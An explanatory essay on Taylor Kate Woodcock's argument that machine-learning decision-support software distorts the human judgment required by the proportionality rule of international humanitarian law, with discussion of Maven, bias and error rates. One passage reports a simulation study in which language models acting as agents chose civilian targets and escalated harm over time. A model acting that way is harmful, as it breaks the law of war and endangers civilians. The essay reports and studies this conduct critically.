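# Taylor Kate Woodcock on machine learning, human agency and proportionality in the law of war

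## What does proportionality require of a commander, and what does Woodcock ask about it?

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it protects people who take no part in the fighting. A commander may attack a lawful target, such as an ammunition depot, knowing that civilians living nearby will probably die, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call this limit proportionality. Commanders and their staffs have to apply it before the attack, often quickly and with incomplete information. Some armed forces now give them machine-learning software to help plan their strikes.

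Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, studies how such software affects the legal judgment. Her article *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024) was published online in November 2023. It then appeared in the January 2024 issue of *Global Society* (volume 38, number 1, pages 100 to 121), a special issue on "The Algorithmic Turn in Security and Warfare". She wrote it as a doctoral researcher in DILEMA, a Dutch-funded project on designing international law and ethics into military AI. Her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), also came out of that project.

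### The targeting rules

The treaty at issue is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Articles 48 and 51 contain the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives at all times and forbids them to aim attacks at civilians. Article 57 requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming them or, failing that, to minimize the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its online casebook that how much is "feasible" remains controversial, since the urgency of destroying a target can count against a precaution that would take time.

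Article 51(5)(b) sets out the proportionality rule. It classes an attack as indiscriminate, and so prohibits it, if the incidental harm the attacker may expect would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 applies the same test, requiring attackers to refrain from such an attack and to cancel or suspend one already under way once it becomes apparent that it is disproportionate. The test applies only to attacks on lawful targets, since aiming at civilians is unlawful whatever the military advantage. Woodcock says the assessment takes place throughout the planning of an attack and again at the end of planning, after the staff have taken every feasible precaution, so that the commander weighs the harm the precautions could not remove.

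The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The prohibition still binds them if it is also customary law, which applies to states whether or not they are party to a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of a long study of state practice, that the prohibition is customary law both in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups.

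Each element of the test is open to interpretation. Incidental harm covers death and injury among civilians and damage to civilian objects, and Woodcock follows those lawyers who also count foreseeable knock-on effects. Harm to civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting does not count. Military advantage has no agreed definition, though the requirement that it be "concrete and direct" rules out gains that nobody can identify or that have little to do with the attack. The treaty does not define "excessive". Woodcock cites an expert manual that clarifies the term a little, where it is interpreted as a "significant imbalance" between harm and advantage.

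The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that a commander's decision is judged on the information reasonably available before the attack. If a bus that nobody could have known about turns onto the road as the bomb falls, the deaths of its passengers do not make the decision unlawful. The commander also has a duty to collect and consider the available information, so a commander who never looked at drone footage that was close at hand is not excused because the attack happened to turn out well.

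Suppose a commander wants to destroy a road bridge that the enemy will use tonight to bring up ammunition. The staff expect the strike to delay the enemy for two days, kill about five people in the houses beside the bridge, and break the water main underneath. The commander has to decide whether five deaths and a district without water are excessive for a two-day delay. Better intelligence might change the five to four or the two days to three, but the commander would still need a rate for weighing days of delay against lives, and the treaty doesn't provide one. Estimating how many of the commander's own soldiers the delay would save doesn't solve this, because it requires a rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives and leaves out the water main. The value of the delay also depends on the wider military situation. Two days may decide whether friendly troops escape if they have to withdraw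 across open ground tomorrow, but may be worth very little on a quiet front, even though the expected harm to civilians is the same.

Some cases are easy even without a common unit. Hardly anyone would defend killing fifty people to destroy one parked truck. But many cases are less clear, and competent people with the same facts can disagree about them.

### A standard, and the commander who applies it

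Woodcock thinks proportionality is better described as a "standard" than a "rule", although lawyers often call it a rule and the customary law study lists it as Rule 14. In the usage she adopts, a rule is specific enough to apply more or less mechanically. For example, a driver going 62 in a 50 zone has broken the speed limit, whatever the weather. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, requires judgment about the circumstances. Proportionality is a standard because someone has to decide what is excessive for a particular target in a particular phase of a war.

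She also draws on the legal scholar David Kennedy, who argued that broad standards both encourage and require professional judgment from those who use force. On this reading, the test's vagueness is part of how it is meant to protect civilians. The drafters could have capped civilian deaths at a number, but they chose wording that makes somebody think about each attack. Woodcock concludes that IHL regulates the quality of the decision as well as its effects. Much of her later argument depends on this conclusion, and a reader who thinks the law of targeting concerns only how many civilians die will not find the rest of it very troubling.

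A commander's judgment about proportionality is measured against that of the "reasonable military commander", a hypothetical officer with the experience, training and understanding of military operations that commanders ordinarily have. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague used this test in 2000. Frits Kalshoven and Liesbeth Zegveld, whose textbook Woodcock quotes, describe the standard as an attacker who is normally alert and reasonably well informed and who makes reasonable use of the information. If such a person could have expected excessive harm, the real commander's sincere belief to the contrary is no defence.

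The test allows a range of acceptable answers, and Woodcock admits that officers will differ within it because they value human life and military gains differently. She calls the standard "intersubjective", meaning that what counts as reasonable comes from training, experience and a shared military culture, and is developed further as commanders make such decisions. This is a fair description of how a professional standard works, but if practice gives reasonableness its meaning, a change in practice can also change that meaning, possibly for the worse and with few people inside the institution noticing.

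### What the software does

Armed forces were using computers in this process well before the current wave of AI. They use collateral damage estimation programs to predict the level of civilian harm to expect from a proposed attack. In the bridge example, such a program would help the staff arrive at the figure of five, but not judge whether five is too many. IHL does not require this estimate, but it feeds into the proportionality assessment, which IHL does require. Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch scholar of proportionality on whom Woodcock relies here, warns that users must interpret the output with sound human judgment, because the intelligence behind it is limited and the predictions are general and leave out the situation on the ground.

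Machine learning could extend such tools, and Woodcock considers its use in assessing military advantage and excessiveness as well as harm. It is a way of making software without writing the rules by hand. To build a program that finds vehicles in drone video, engineers gather many images in which people have marked the vehicles. They then run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its output comes closer to the marks. The resulting model encodes statistical patterns from those images. Given a new image, it returns a probability that some object in it is a vehicle. Some methods need no marked examples, but Woodcock's argument depends only on what the methods have in common, which is that the model comes from patterns in data or in a simulated training environment rather than from explicitly programmed rules.

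Woodcock writes about decision-support systems, software that informs or advises a human decision-maker but does not itself use force. She distinguishes two kinds. A recommendation system proposes an answer, in this case whether an attack would be proportionate. An information system supplies facts or estimates, such as how many civilians are in an area, and leaves the assessment to people. She argues that recommendation systems are unfit for their purpose and that information systems can still distort people's judgment. Recommendation systems are hypothetical in her article, where she assumes, "without conceding", that someone could build one.

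Woodcock's examples of military software are real systems. Gotham, from the American company Palantir, stores and searches very large data sets to help analysts find patterns and relationships. The US Air Force's Sentinel system produces and distributes intelligence for targeting, weapon selection and other tasks. She also mentions the Chinese system StarSee, the Russian system Bylina, 2023 reports of AI use in Israeli targeting, and a US task force on military uses of generative AI.

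The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, is a more recent and much larger example. It brings satellite images, drone video and other intelligence together on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, computer-vision models find possible targets and put a yellow box around them on the screen, and human analysts review the labels. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the Pentagon's chief digital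 and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes around the clock, although many teams work at once.

Although Maven makes recommendations, most of the public evidence suggests that on proportionality it is only an information system in Woodcock's scheme. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that it identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. But advice on which aircraft to send does not address whether the expected deaths are excessive, and CSIS's list of baseline capabilities includes no legal assessment of strikes. However, BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* says that Maven "reportedly" evaluates the legal grounds for strikes before a human sees the options. That is thin evidence for a large claim, but if it is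 right, something close to the system that Woodcock treated as a hypothesis is already in use.

### Agency as taking part in a practice

Most of the diplomatic argument about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Woodcock turned to decision-support software partly because armed forces can adopt it with far fewer obstacles and much less scrutiny. In 2023 seven states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. Under the articles' guidance on proportionality, a force using such a weapon should consider factors such as whether civilians will be present and how well the weapon performs. She found that states had not addressed proportionality for decision-support software in the same talks.

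The common demand in those talks is for "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep enough control over the use of force. Woodcock objects that nobody has settled how the phrase relates to existing IHL or how an armed force would put it into effect. Woodcock also objects that people who use the phrase tend to picture one individual facing one machine. In practice, targeting involves a chain of command, and intelligence analysts, planners and legal advisers all contribute to the commander's final decision.

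Her alternative starts from the view, which she gave in an Asser Institute interview (2023), that international law is a practice as well as a body of rules, and that much of it happens outside courtrooms. A legal adviser and an officer are doing international law when the adviser tells a planning cell that a strike looks excessive and the officer answers that the bridge matters more than the adviser thinks. They apply a norm to facts, and the people around them judge the argument by shared standards. She uses "human agency" to mean people's involvement in such a practice. She sets aside philosophical questions about intention and free will, and looks at how people act when they reason with the law and at what increases or reduces their part in it.

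Woodcock therefore asks whether commanders and their staffs can still make the assessment the law requires of them once they work with machine learning software. A legal review of a new weapon instead checks whether its use would break the law, and much of the debate is about whether machines could comply with IHL better than soldiers do. Woodcock thinks that comparison is misconceived, because the obligations fall on people and because a model's output is a different kind of thing from a human judgment.

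A comparison in the CSIS account suggests why the group matters as much as the individual. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the new one had roughly 20. The comparison measures targeting efficiency, not the quality of legal reasoning, and many of the 2,000 were presumably moving data between systems, which did not make civilians safer. Still, the smaller cell would have far fewer people to question an estimate or raise a doubt. A test of individual control would miss this difference, because a commander could be in full control of every strike in both cells.

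Woodcock's definition of agency sets no minimum level of involvement, so even an officer who clicks "approve" every four minutes counts as involved. She takes the threshold from the norm being applied. Because proportionality is a standard, it requires people who understand the military setting, and what a death in it means, to judge the particular attack. Software threatens their agency to the extent that it replaces or distorts that judgment.

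## Can machine-learning software advise whether an attack is proportionate?

Suppose the staff planning the strike on the bridge enter the five expected deaths, the broken water main and the two-day delay into a recommendation system, and it returns "proportionate, 83%". Woodcock argues that the commander could not properly rely on this answer, because the process that produced it is too different from a proportionality assessment to support one.

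Woodcock argues from three premises. First, a proportionality assessment depends on the circumstances of one attack, whereas a model scores the attack by its fit to training data. Second, commanders compare things that have no common measure, using a sense of what is reasonable that they learn in military institutions, whereas a model works with quantities. Third, the assessment involves valuing human life, which a model cannot do. She concludes that recommendation systems are unfit for their purpose, and that a commander who relied on one would change the nature of the assessment.

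Woodcock leaves aside, in a footnote, the question of whether anyone could build such a system, and researchers have since taken it up. *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* sets out two models, one that sorts attacks into proportional and disproportional and one that grades them by degree. Both are Bayesian belief networks, which link the factors in a problem so that the probability of each depends on others. Software can evidently produce such a classification, but it is hard to show that a commander has any reason to believe it.

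### Judging one attack by others

A model trained on past strikes would score the bridge by how closely its recorded features match patterns in those strikes. If commanders approved most of the night attacks in the data, darkness could raise the score, whether or not it affects the people in the houses. Woodcock takes her account of machine learning largely from two technical critics. Momin Malik wrote in 2020 that such models draw conclusions about an individual from trends in a group, and Gary Marcus wrote in 2018 that they find correlations rather than causes. In a 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Woodcock described a system that seemed to recognise wolves but was relying on the snow behind them. People discovered that mistake, but she said most systems remain a black box.

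Woodcock thinks more data would not solve the problem, because a commander also draws on the aims of the war, the strategy and the limits under which the force is working. Staff could enter those things into the software too, but a form has room only for what its designers thought of. An officer who learns that the bridge is also the only way out for civilians leaving the town can see that this matters and why, even if the form has no box for it. Commanders also generalise from earlier cases, but Woodcock thinks they differ from the software because they understand enough of the setting to tell which features of those cases were relevant.

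This argument works well against a program that takes a fixed list of inputs and outputs a score, but less well against the language models that armed forces have begun to use. *Global Society* received *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* on 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Woodcock mentions generative AI in the published version, but her account of how a model processes a case comes from the earlier technical literature.

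A language model also encodes statistical patterns from its training data, but the staff can describe the attack to it in ordinary prose, including the civilians who need the bridge, and ask for reasons. They can then change one fact and see whether the answer changes as it should. This is no guarantee, because the reasons given may not be what produced the answer. A model trained on other cases may still produce output that reflects the circumstances of this one, but that has to be tested.

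Woodcock has kept to her view. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) say that language models are optimized for "fluency and pattern completion, not legal reasoning". This describes the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which developers reward models for solving problems correctly. In any case, we cannot infer what a finished model can do from its training goal alone.

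### Language models on legal questions

The available tests are relevant to this question but don't directly answer it. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading models requests that explicitly violated IHL. Most refused, although their refusals varied in clarity and consistency. Such requests are among the easier ones to judge under the law, because a model can refuse to help attack civilians by recognising a prohibition, without having to weigh anything.

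For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world, with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 choosing the targets. All three models chose some civilian targets, which violates the principle of distinction, and their breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on. On Drinkall's measure, the average casualty value of their choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

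Developers have since released much stronger models, and an agent that picks bad targets in a war game might still give a decent answer to a question about proportionality. The large gap between the models is probably the more lasting finding. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses a level of legal and moral risk.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an exam in legal reasoning, though it covers human rights law, a neighbouring field. The researchers wrote realistic scenarios, had human rights lawyers and other professionals annotate them, and tested models on the steps of a legal analysis, ending with proposed remedies. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, and accuracy on individual tasks from 0.03 to 0.77. A commander would not want a legal adviser who scored this low. But the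 test is a pilot, and a model's weakness in human rights law may not carry over to the law of targeting.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) report in *Testing the Limits* that the safety tests AI companies use to decide whether a language model is fit for sale do not cover international law or military decision support. So there is little evidence that language models give good advice on proportionality. This is a sound reason not to rely on them now, but it does not establish Woodcock's claim that such systems are unfit because of how they produce their output.

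A proper test of the software would also be hard to design. Testers would need a set of attacks correctly labelled as proportionate or disproportionate, and experts disagree about how to label them.

### Weighing without a common measure

Woodcock argues that a model cannot find excessive harm in data as it might find a vehicle in a photograph, because no common unit measures both days of delay and lives. In her account, commanders manage without such a unit because their profession gives them a shared sense of what is reasonable. If so, one would expect commanders to judge the same attack in broadly similar ways.

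For *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople to make proportionality decisions. They checked whether the experts converged, whether the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, and how much biases affected the answers. The experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, while the laypeople did not. But the experts did not converge reasonably well on how many civilians an attack on a lawful target may kill.

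*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, likewise found that relevant facts affect judgments about whether targeted killings are proportionate. The two experiments suggest that professionals know what makes an attack harder to justify but disagree about when harm becomes "excessive".

This is awkward for Woodcock. She allows for disagreement within a range, but a standard that gets its meaning from shared understanding needs some limit on that range. An experiment on paper leaves out the staff discussion in which officers might talk each other out of an extreme view, so it may overstate how much they disagree in practice. Even so, if the experts don't share a sense of what is reasonable, it is hard to fault software for lacking one.

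The same result is at least as much of a problem for anyone who wants to build a recommendation system. If engineers train it on experts' verdicts, its answers will depend on which experts they hired. The program could give the same answer to the same case every time, which no group of officers will do. That has some value for civilians, who would otherwise depend on which commander is on duty. But the program could also be too permissive every time, and the armed force would be applying a single disputed judgment to every attack instead of relying on many.

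Some lawyers suggest that people could do the weighing in advance. In 2014, Marco Sassóli suggested that better technology might make it possible to develop criteria for proportionality and program them into autonomous weapons. In 2013, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher discussed setting such weapons to conservative or adjustable levels of civilian harm. Advisory software could work in the same way. A headquarters might decide that destroying a certain kind of bridge justifies at most six civilian deaths, and the program would then check whether the estimated death toll exceeds six.

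This answers much of Woodcock's objection, because people have done the weighing and the machine only compares two numbers. However, they have weighed a type of target, not the particular attack, whose value depends on the wider military situation. Officers who reset the limit for each attack are making the judgment themselves, while leaving it fixed turns a standard into a rule. A low limit could still be useful if commanders had to seek higher approval to exceed it, as long as nobody treats a number below it as permission.

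It is also unclear how qualitative the law still is. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality and AI decision support suit each other, because both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to represent the world as data. On this view, legal commentary on proportionality was a form of decision support before computers were involved. If that is right, Woodcock distinguishes too sharply between the law and the machine. But this gives little reason to use the software, since a habit of quantifying that predates AI can still leave out what matters.

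### The model Woodcock helped to design

Woodcock had already worked on a computational approach to the problem with Tomasz Zurek, Magdalena Pacholska and Tom van Engers. Their Asser Institute working paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), presented a weighting model for military decision-support systems that compares expected incidental harm with expected military advantage. *Global Society* received Woodcock's article ten months later.

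The two works do not directly contradict each other, because a person can design a model of a legal test without thinking that commanders should follow its output. Her point about training data also may not apply to a program whose factors and weights people write by hand. A lawyer can read and dispute those, which is difficult with patterns that a model has learned. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, two of whom were her co-authors, were interested in combining the approaches. Their paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* described a hypothetical targeting system that is both data-driven and knowledge-driven.

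Her point about the missing common measure is harder to reconcile with the model. Any program that weighs harm against advantage needs some way to compare them, whether the weights come from data or from a lawyer. If Woodcock is right in the article that proportionality does not allow such a comparison, the weighting model cannot carry out the assessment. Either she became more sceptical, or she saw the model as a way to study the legal test and not as something for a commander to obey. The second reading makes the works consistent, but it gives the model a much smaller role than that of a working adviser.

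A later simulation shows how modelling choices can distort the numbers. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated a person and an AI system jointly assessing a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. They assigned a starting value to each factor, including 0.50 for the person's expertise, 0.40 for the AI's competence and 0.35 for the uncertainty of the environment. The proportionality score stayed slightly positive for the first 30 minutes. Then trust in the AI collapsed and the person withdrew authority from it. The military advantage fell below zero because the modellers had made it depend partly on how much authority the AI held.

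In law, the advantage of disabling an air-defence network does not depend on how much the attackers trust their software. Maathuis and Cools were studying teamwork, not offering legal advice, but a commander who saw only the score would not know that it was based on the opposite assumption. Maathuis (2026) writes that current tools often treat proportionality as a fixed threshold or a linear trade-off, and so fail to capture how it changes over time and from place to place.

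### Valuing a life

Woodcock's last premise draws on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Under the clause, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in situations that treaties do not cover. The clause's legal force is disputed. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but would not declare the weapons unlawful on that basis alone.

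Woodcock uses the clause more modestly, as a sign that the legal test of proportionality includes a moral concern for human life. She does not argue that it bans recommendation systems. She also cites Christof Heyns, who wrote in a 2013 report as the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so cannot grasp what it means to take a life. Woodcock adds that people can value life because they are sentient and will die themselves.

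But the law may require only a sound decision, not a decision-maker capable of valuing life. The test in the treaty is what harm the attacker may expect and whether it would be excessive, not how the commander feels about it. An officer might care nothing for the civilians at risk, but know the law, fear a court martial and call off every attack that a reasonable commander would call off. It is hard to say which part of the proportionality rule this officer would have broken. Woodcock herself accepts that a commander need not hold any particular ethical theory.

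She could answer that the reasonable commander is an imagined human being who does value life, and that somebody without that capacity would sooner or later misjudge a case. That is plausible, but it makes the capacity a means to sound decisions, and whether software can reach them by other means becomes a question for testing. Heyns was also writing about autonomous weapons, where no person makes the final choice. With a recommendation system, the commander still can. A casualty table has no grasp of mortality either, and nobody thinks this makes it useless to a commander who does. Of the three premises, this one seems to me—

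at least against software that only advises—the weakest.

The Asser Institute (2023) announced the article with the more cautious claim that these systems "currently lack the capacity" for such judgments. The word "currently" doesn't fit an argument from mortality, because better software would not make a system mortal. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue more directly against autonomous weapons, even if the weapons follow the rules on hostilities better than people do. Their argument is explicitly about how people ought to wage war, so it doesn't depend on whether the wording of Article 51 requires human feeling.

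### Would machines do better than soldiers?

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American scholar of the law of war, denied in 2020 that the law requires human judgment. He noted that states disagree about whether a human must decide which targets to select and engage. He also argued that existing legal reviews of new weapons can deal with accountability and predictability, so there is no legal basis for banning or limiting weapons just because they use machine learning. He may well be right that no general requirement exists, but Woodcock's argument does not depend on one. She asks what a particular rule requires, and a duty to decide what is excessive could require human judgment even if other duties do not.

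Kevin Jon Heller's challenge, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), concerns results. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state must prove this. He thinks machines may pass the test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Fear, fatigue and bias distort soldiers' decisions, and no exercise can fully prepare them, because none can safely reproduce the fear of death. He asks what the moral argument is against using a machine if its unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones.

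Heller also complains that critics assert the need for human judgment without explaining it. He says much of IHL has a "machine logic" of visible, either-or distinctions, such as whether a soldier is fighting or surrendering. Woodcock, however, does offer an explanation in the case of proportionality. Visible signs may help to establish whether the people beside the bridge are civilians, but nothing visible shows whether five of their deaths are too many for a two-day delay.

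In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reject the side-by-side comparison, saying that it forces people into a framework made for machines. They also say that Heller should compare soldiers with systems as those systems actually perform, not with an imagined perfect one. Heller can accept the second point, since his test is about actual performance.

Klonowska and Woodcock raise a harder problem for him. In their chapter, according to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they criticise the choice between human and machine as misleading, because people and software work together in new ways once armed forces adopt AI. They also argue that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create false expectations about war. A program could estimate casualties more accurately than any officer and still leave civilians worse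 off if the staff used the time it saved to approve more attacks. The two researchers say in Stories of Purpose The Hague's *AI in the battlefield* that "even a well-performing AI-enabled system" can have unintended consequences.

This is a good reason to change the comparison, but not to abandon it. One could compare similar staffs with and without the software, and Heller's question about civilian deaths would still apply. The result would be hard to interpret for proportionality, because fewer deaths might mean better judgment or just fewer attacks, and experts would disagree about which of the remaining attacks were excessive. But if the staff with the software did more checking and killed fewer civilians for the same military gains, it would be odd to object that the program's output was not a legal judgment.

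### From the output to the commander

Woodcock shows fairly convincingly that an output such as "proportionate, 83%" is not a legal judgment, but she moves rather quickly from there to its effect on the person who reads it. A commander who sees the output does not necessarily stop making a legal judgment. Commanders are supposed to read a legal adviser's memo and then decide, even though the memo is not their own judgment either.

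Woodcock's objections, above all the lack of a common measure for civilian harm and military advantage, are serious if an armed force wants the system to do the weighing. But a headquarters could use the same program only to pick out attacks that deserve a second look, and never to clear one. The program could do this without understanding proportionality, but it would have to flag enough of the doubtful cases to be worth the staff's time, and the staff would have to keep examining the attacks it did not flag. Whether they would do so depends on how people behave, and we can't determine that by studying machine learning alone.

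In her thesis, Woodcock accepts that practitioners who use decision-support systems may still be able to make targeting decisions. But the systems may shape the "choice architectures" within which people decide, meaning how options and information reach them. This is easier to defend than the claim that relying on a recommendation displaces judgment, but it also makes the recommendation itself less important. A map that shows some houses and omits others can shape the decision about the bridge even if it includes no assessment of whether the attack is proportionate.

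## How can software that only supplies information change the judgment?

In the bridge example, an information system might only count the people in the houses and leave the weighing to the commander. Woodcock argues that even this can distort the decision, because commanders weigh the harm they expect, and that expectation comes partly from the software. She reasons that machine learning can be unreliable in war and can carry bias, and that people often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. She notes that recommendation systems may have the same faults.

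### Reliability outside the test

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the training data. A model trained on footage of a dry region in summer may find nearly everyone in the held-back clips but miss people in heavy coats on the smoke-covered streets of a winter town. Woodcock calls this overfitting. Engineers usually reserve that word for a model that has fitted accidental details of its training examples and so does badly even on new examples of the same kind. They call the failure in the winter town distribution shift. The held-back clips would reveal overfitting but not distribution shift, so an armed force may discover the shift only during the war. Woodcock told the University of Amsterdam that an accuracy rate only indicates how a system performs in a test environment.

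Woodcock doubts that armed forces could afford to collect and label examples of every situation they might meet. An enemy can also create new situations on purpose. In 2017 researchers 3D-printed a plastic turtle that an image classifier labeled as a rifle. A similar mistake about an object a civilian is carrying could make them look like a fighter.

Much of her technical evidence dates from 2018 or earlier, and newer models handle unfamiliar images better because they are trained on far more varied data. But even a better model can't recover information that the sensors didn't record. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, lists faulty sensors and noisy or mislabelled data among the things that make current decision-support systems less reliable.

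Human Rights Watch (2024) described a real case of missing data in Gaza, where the Israeli military used signals from phone masts to monitor the evacuation of civilians. People whose phones have no power do not show up in such data. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station had stopped working, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. Human Rights Watch warned that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area had few or no civilians left and that they could therefore attack it. It did not find that this had happened in a particular strike. The same problem could arise without machine learning, since a hand-drawn map of the phone signals would be just as misleading.

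### Where bias comes from

Woodcock takes three kinds of bias from *The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler 2020), a critical essay on machine learning by two media scholars. Historical bias exists in a society before anyone builds the software. Dataset bias comes from the people who prepare and label the training examples. Algorithmic bias arises when the learning algorithm, which compresses the data and loses detail, further amplifies both. The essay's example of dataset bias is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was central to the development of image recognition. One of its categories for pictures of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person".

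In a targeting system, all three could add to the same error. Suppose troops in an earlier war treated most young men in a district as fighters, and their records became training data. The analysts who label the video then mark anyone with a long object as armed. The model learns the common pattern and misses rare exceptions, such as shepherds who carry rifles to protect their animals. The software would then report many shepherds as fighters, even though nobody had decided that it should.

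People made the original mistakes in this example, so it gives no reason to prefer officers working without software. In the interview, Woodcock said that AI reproduces such mistakes systematically and in a way that is hard to contest. One officer's prejudice affects that officer's cases, and a colleague may object. If every headquarters uses the same model, the colleague sees the same wrong label. But testers can run a model on thousands of images of men and women and measure how its errors differ between the two, which they can hardly do with an officer. That helps only if they run the test and somebody acts on the result. Woodcock adds that users who trust the software too much may see no need to check it.

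### Explaining the output

If an analyst reports twelve people in a house, the commander can ask how the analyst knows and decide how much weight to give the report. Woodcock argues that the opacity of machine learning makes it difficult to question and weigh a system's output in this way. It also makes it harder for investigators or a court to establish afterwards why the commander considered the attack proportionate. In an earlier Asser Institute interview, she said that people cannot fully justify their own decision if they cannot justify the system's output.

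At a minimum, she wants commanders to have a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced the output in question, and a justification of how they used it. She doesn't ask for a complete technical explanation.

The second requirement is hard to reconcile with her statement elsewhere in the article that such models make predictions "without the possibility of explanation". If that were literally true, no machine-learning system could meet her minimum, and information systems would be as unfit as recommendation systems. She does not conclude this. Pasquinelli and Joler are more careful: they accept that nobody can retrace the steps inside a deep neural network, but object to talk of AI as an occult power that people cannot study or control.

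Her minimum is easier to meet if a practical explanation is enough. The program could show which video frames it used, when the drone recorded them, and which object led it to label a man as armed. An analyst could then see that the supposed rifle was a shovel, even without knowing how the program calculated its result.

A program's track record may be more useful than an explanation of how it works. A commander who knows how often the program miscounts people at night in similar towns can judge how far to trust its count without that explanation. Without such a record, a plausible explanation could make people overconfident.

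The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports that one expert at a workshop on autonomous weapons held that users need to understand how an algorithm works if it recommends actions, but not necessarily if it only describes things. On that view, Woodcock asks too much of people who use information systems. But a description that includes who counts as a civilian can largely settle a decision.

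### The missing civilians

Woodcock's main example is software that reports on civilian presence in an area. It could show a commander how many people are there and which of them are fighters, or civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Anyone the software puts in either group no longer counts towards incidental harm. She compares this with "signature" strikes, in which attackers picked out people by patterns of behaviour that looked suspicious, such as being a man of a certain age who carried a weapon in a certain area. She considers these strikes legally dubious. A model trained on records of such decisions could reproduce the pattern, or rely on a substitute for it, without the commander being able to tell.

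Woodcock gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters, and the software correctly labels 90% of the fighters and 90% of the civilians.

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilians | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About two-thirds of the people flagged as fighters are civilians. The software flags nearly all of the fighters and only a small share of the civilians, but there are far more civilians than fighters. Suppose that 14 flagged people, typical of those flagged in the town, are in the area of a planned strike. Nine or ten of them would be civilians whom the estimate of incidental harm leaves out. If the staff also count the deaths of 14 fighters as part of the military advantage, the same error makes the attack look more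 valuable as well as less harmful.

Developers could easily miss this in a test. If they tried the software on 500 fighters and 500 civilians, it would flag 450 fighters and 50 civilians, so only one flagged person in ten would be a civilian. The software would be 90% accurate in both the test and the town, but a flagged person in the town would be much more likely to be a civilian.

Staff who knew the error rates could correct for them and work back from the 140 flags to about 50 fighters, but they would have to be sure of the rates. If the software wrongly flagged 14% of civilians instead of 10%, it would produce the same 140 flags in a town with no fighters. A change of season or a poor camera could easily cause a difference of that size, which is why Woodcock's point about reliability matters so much here.

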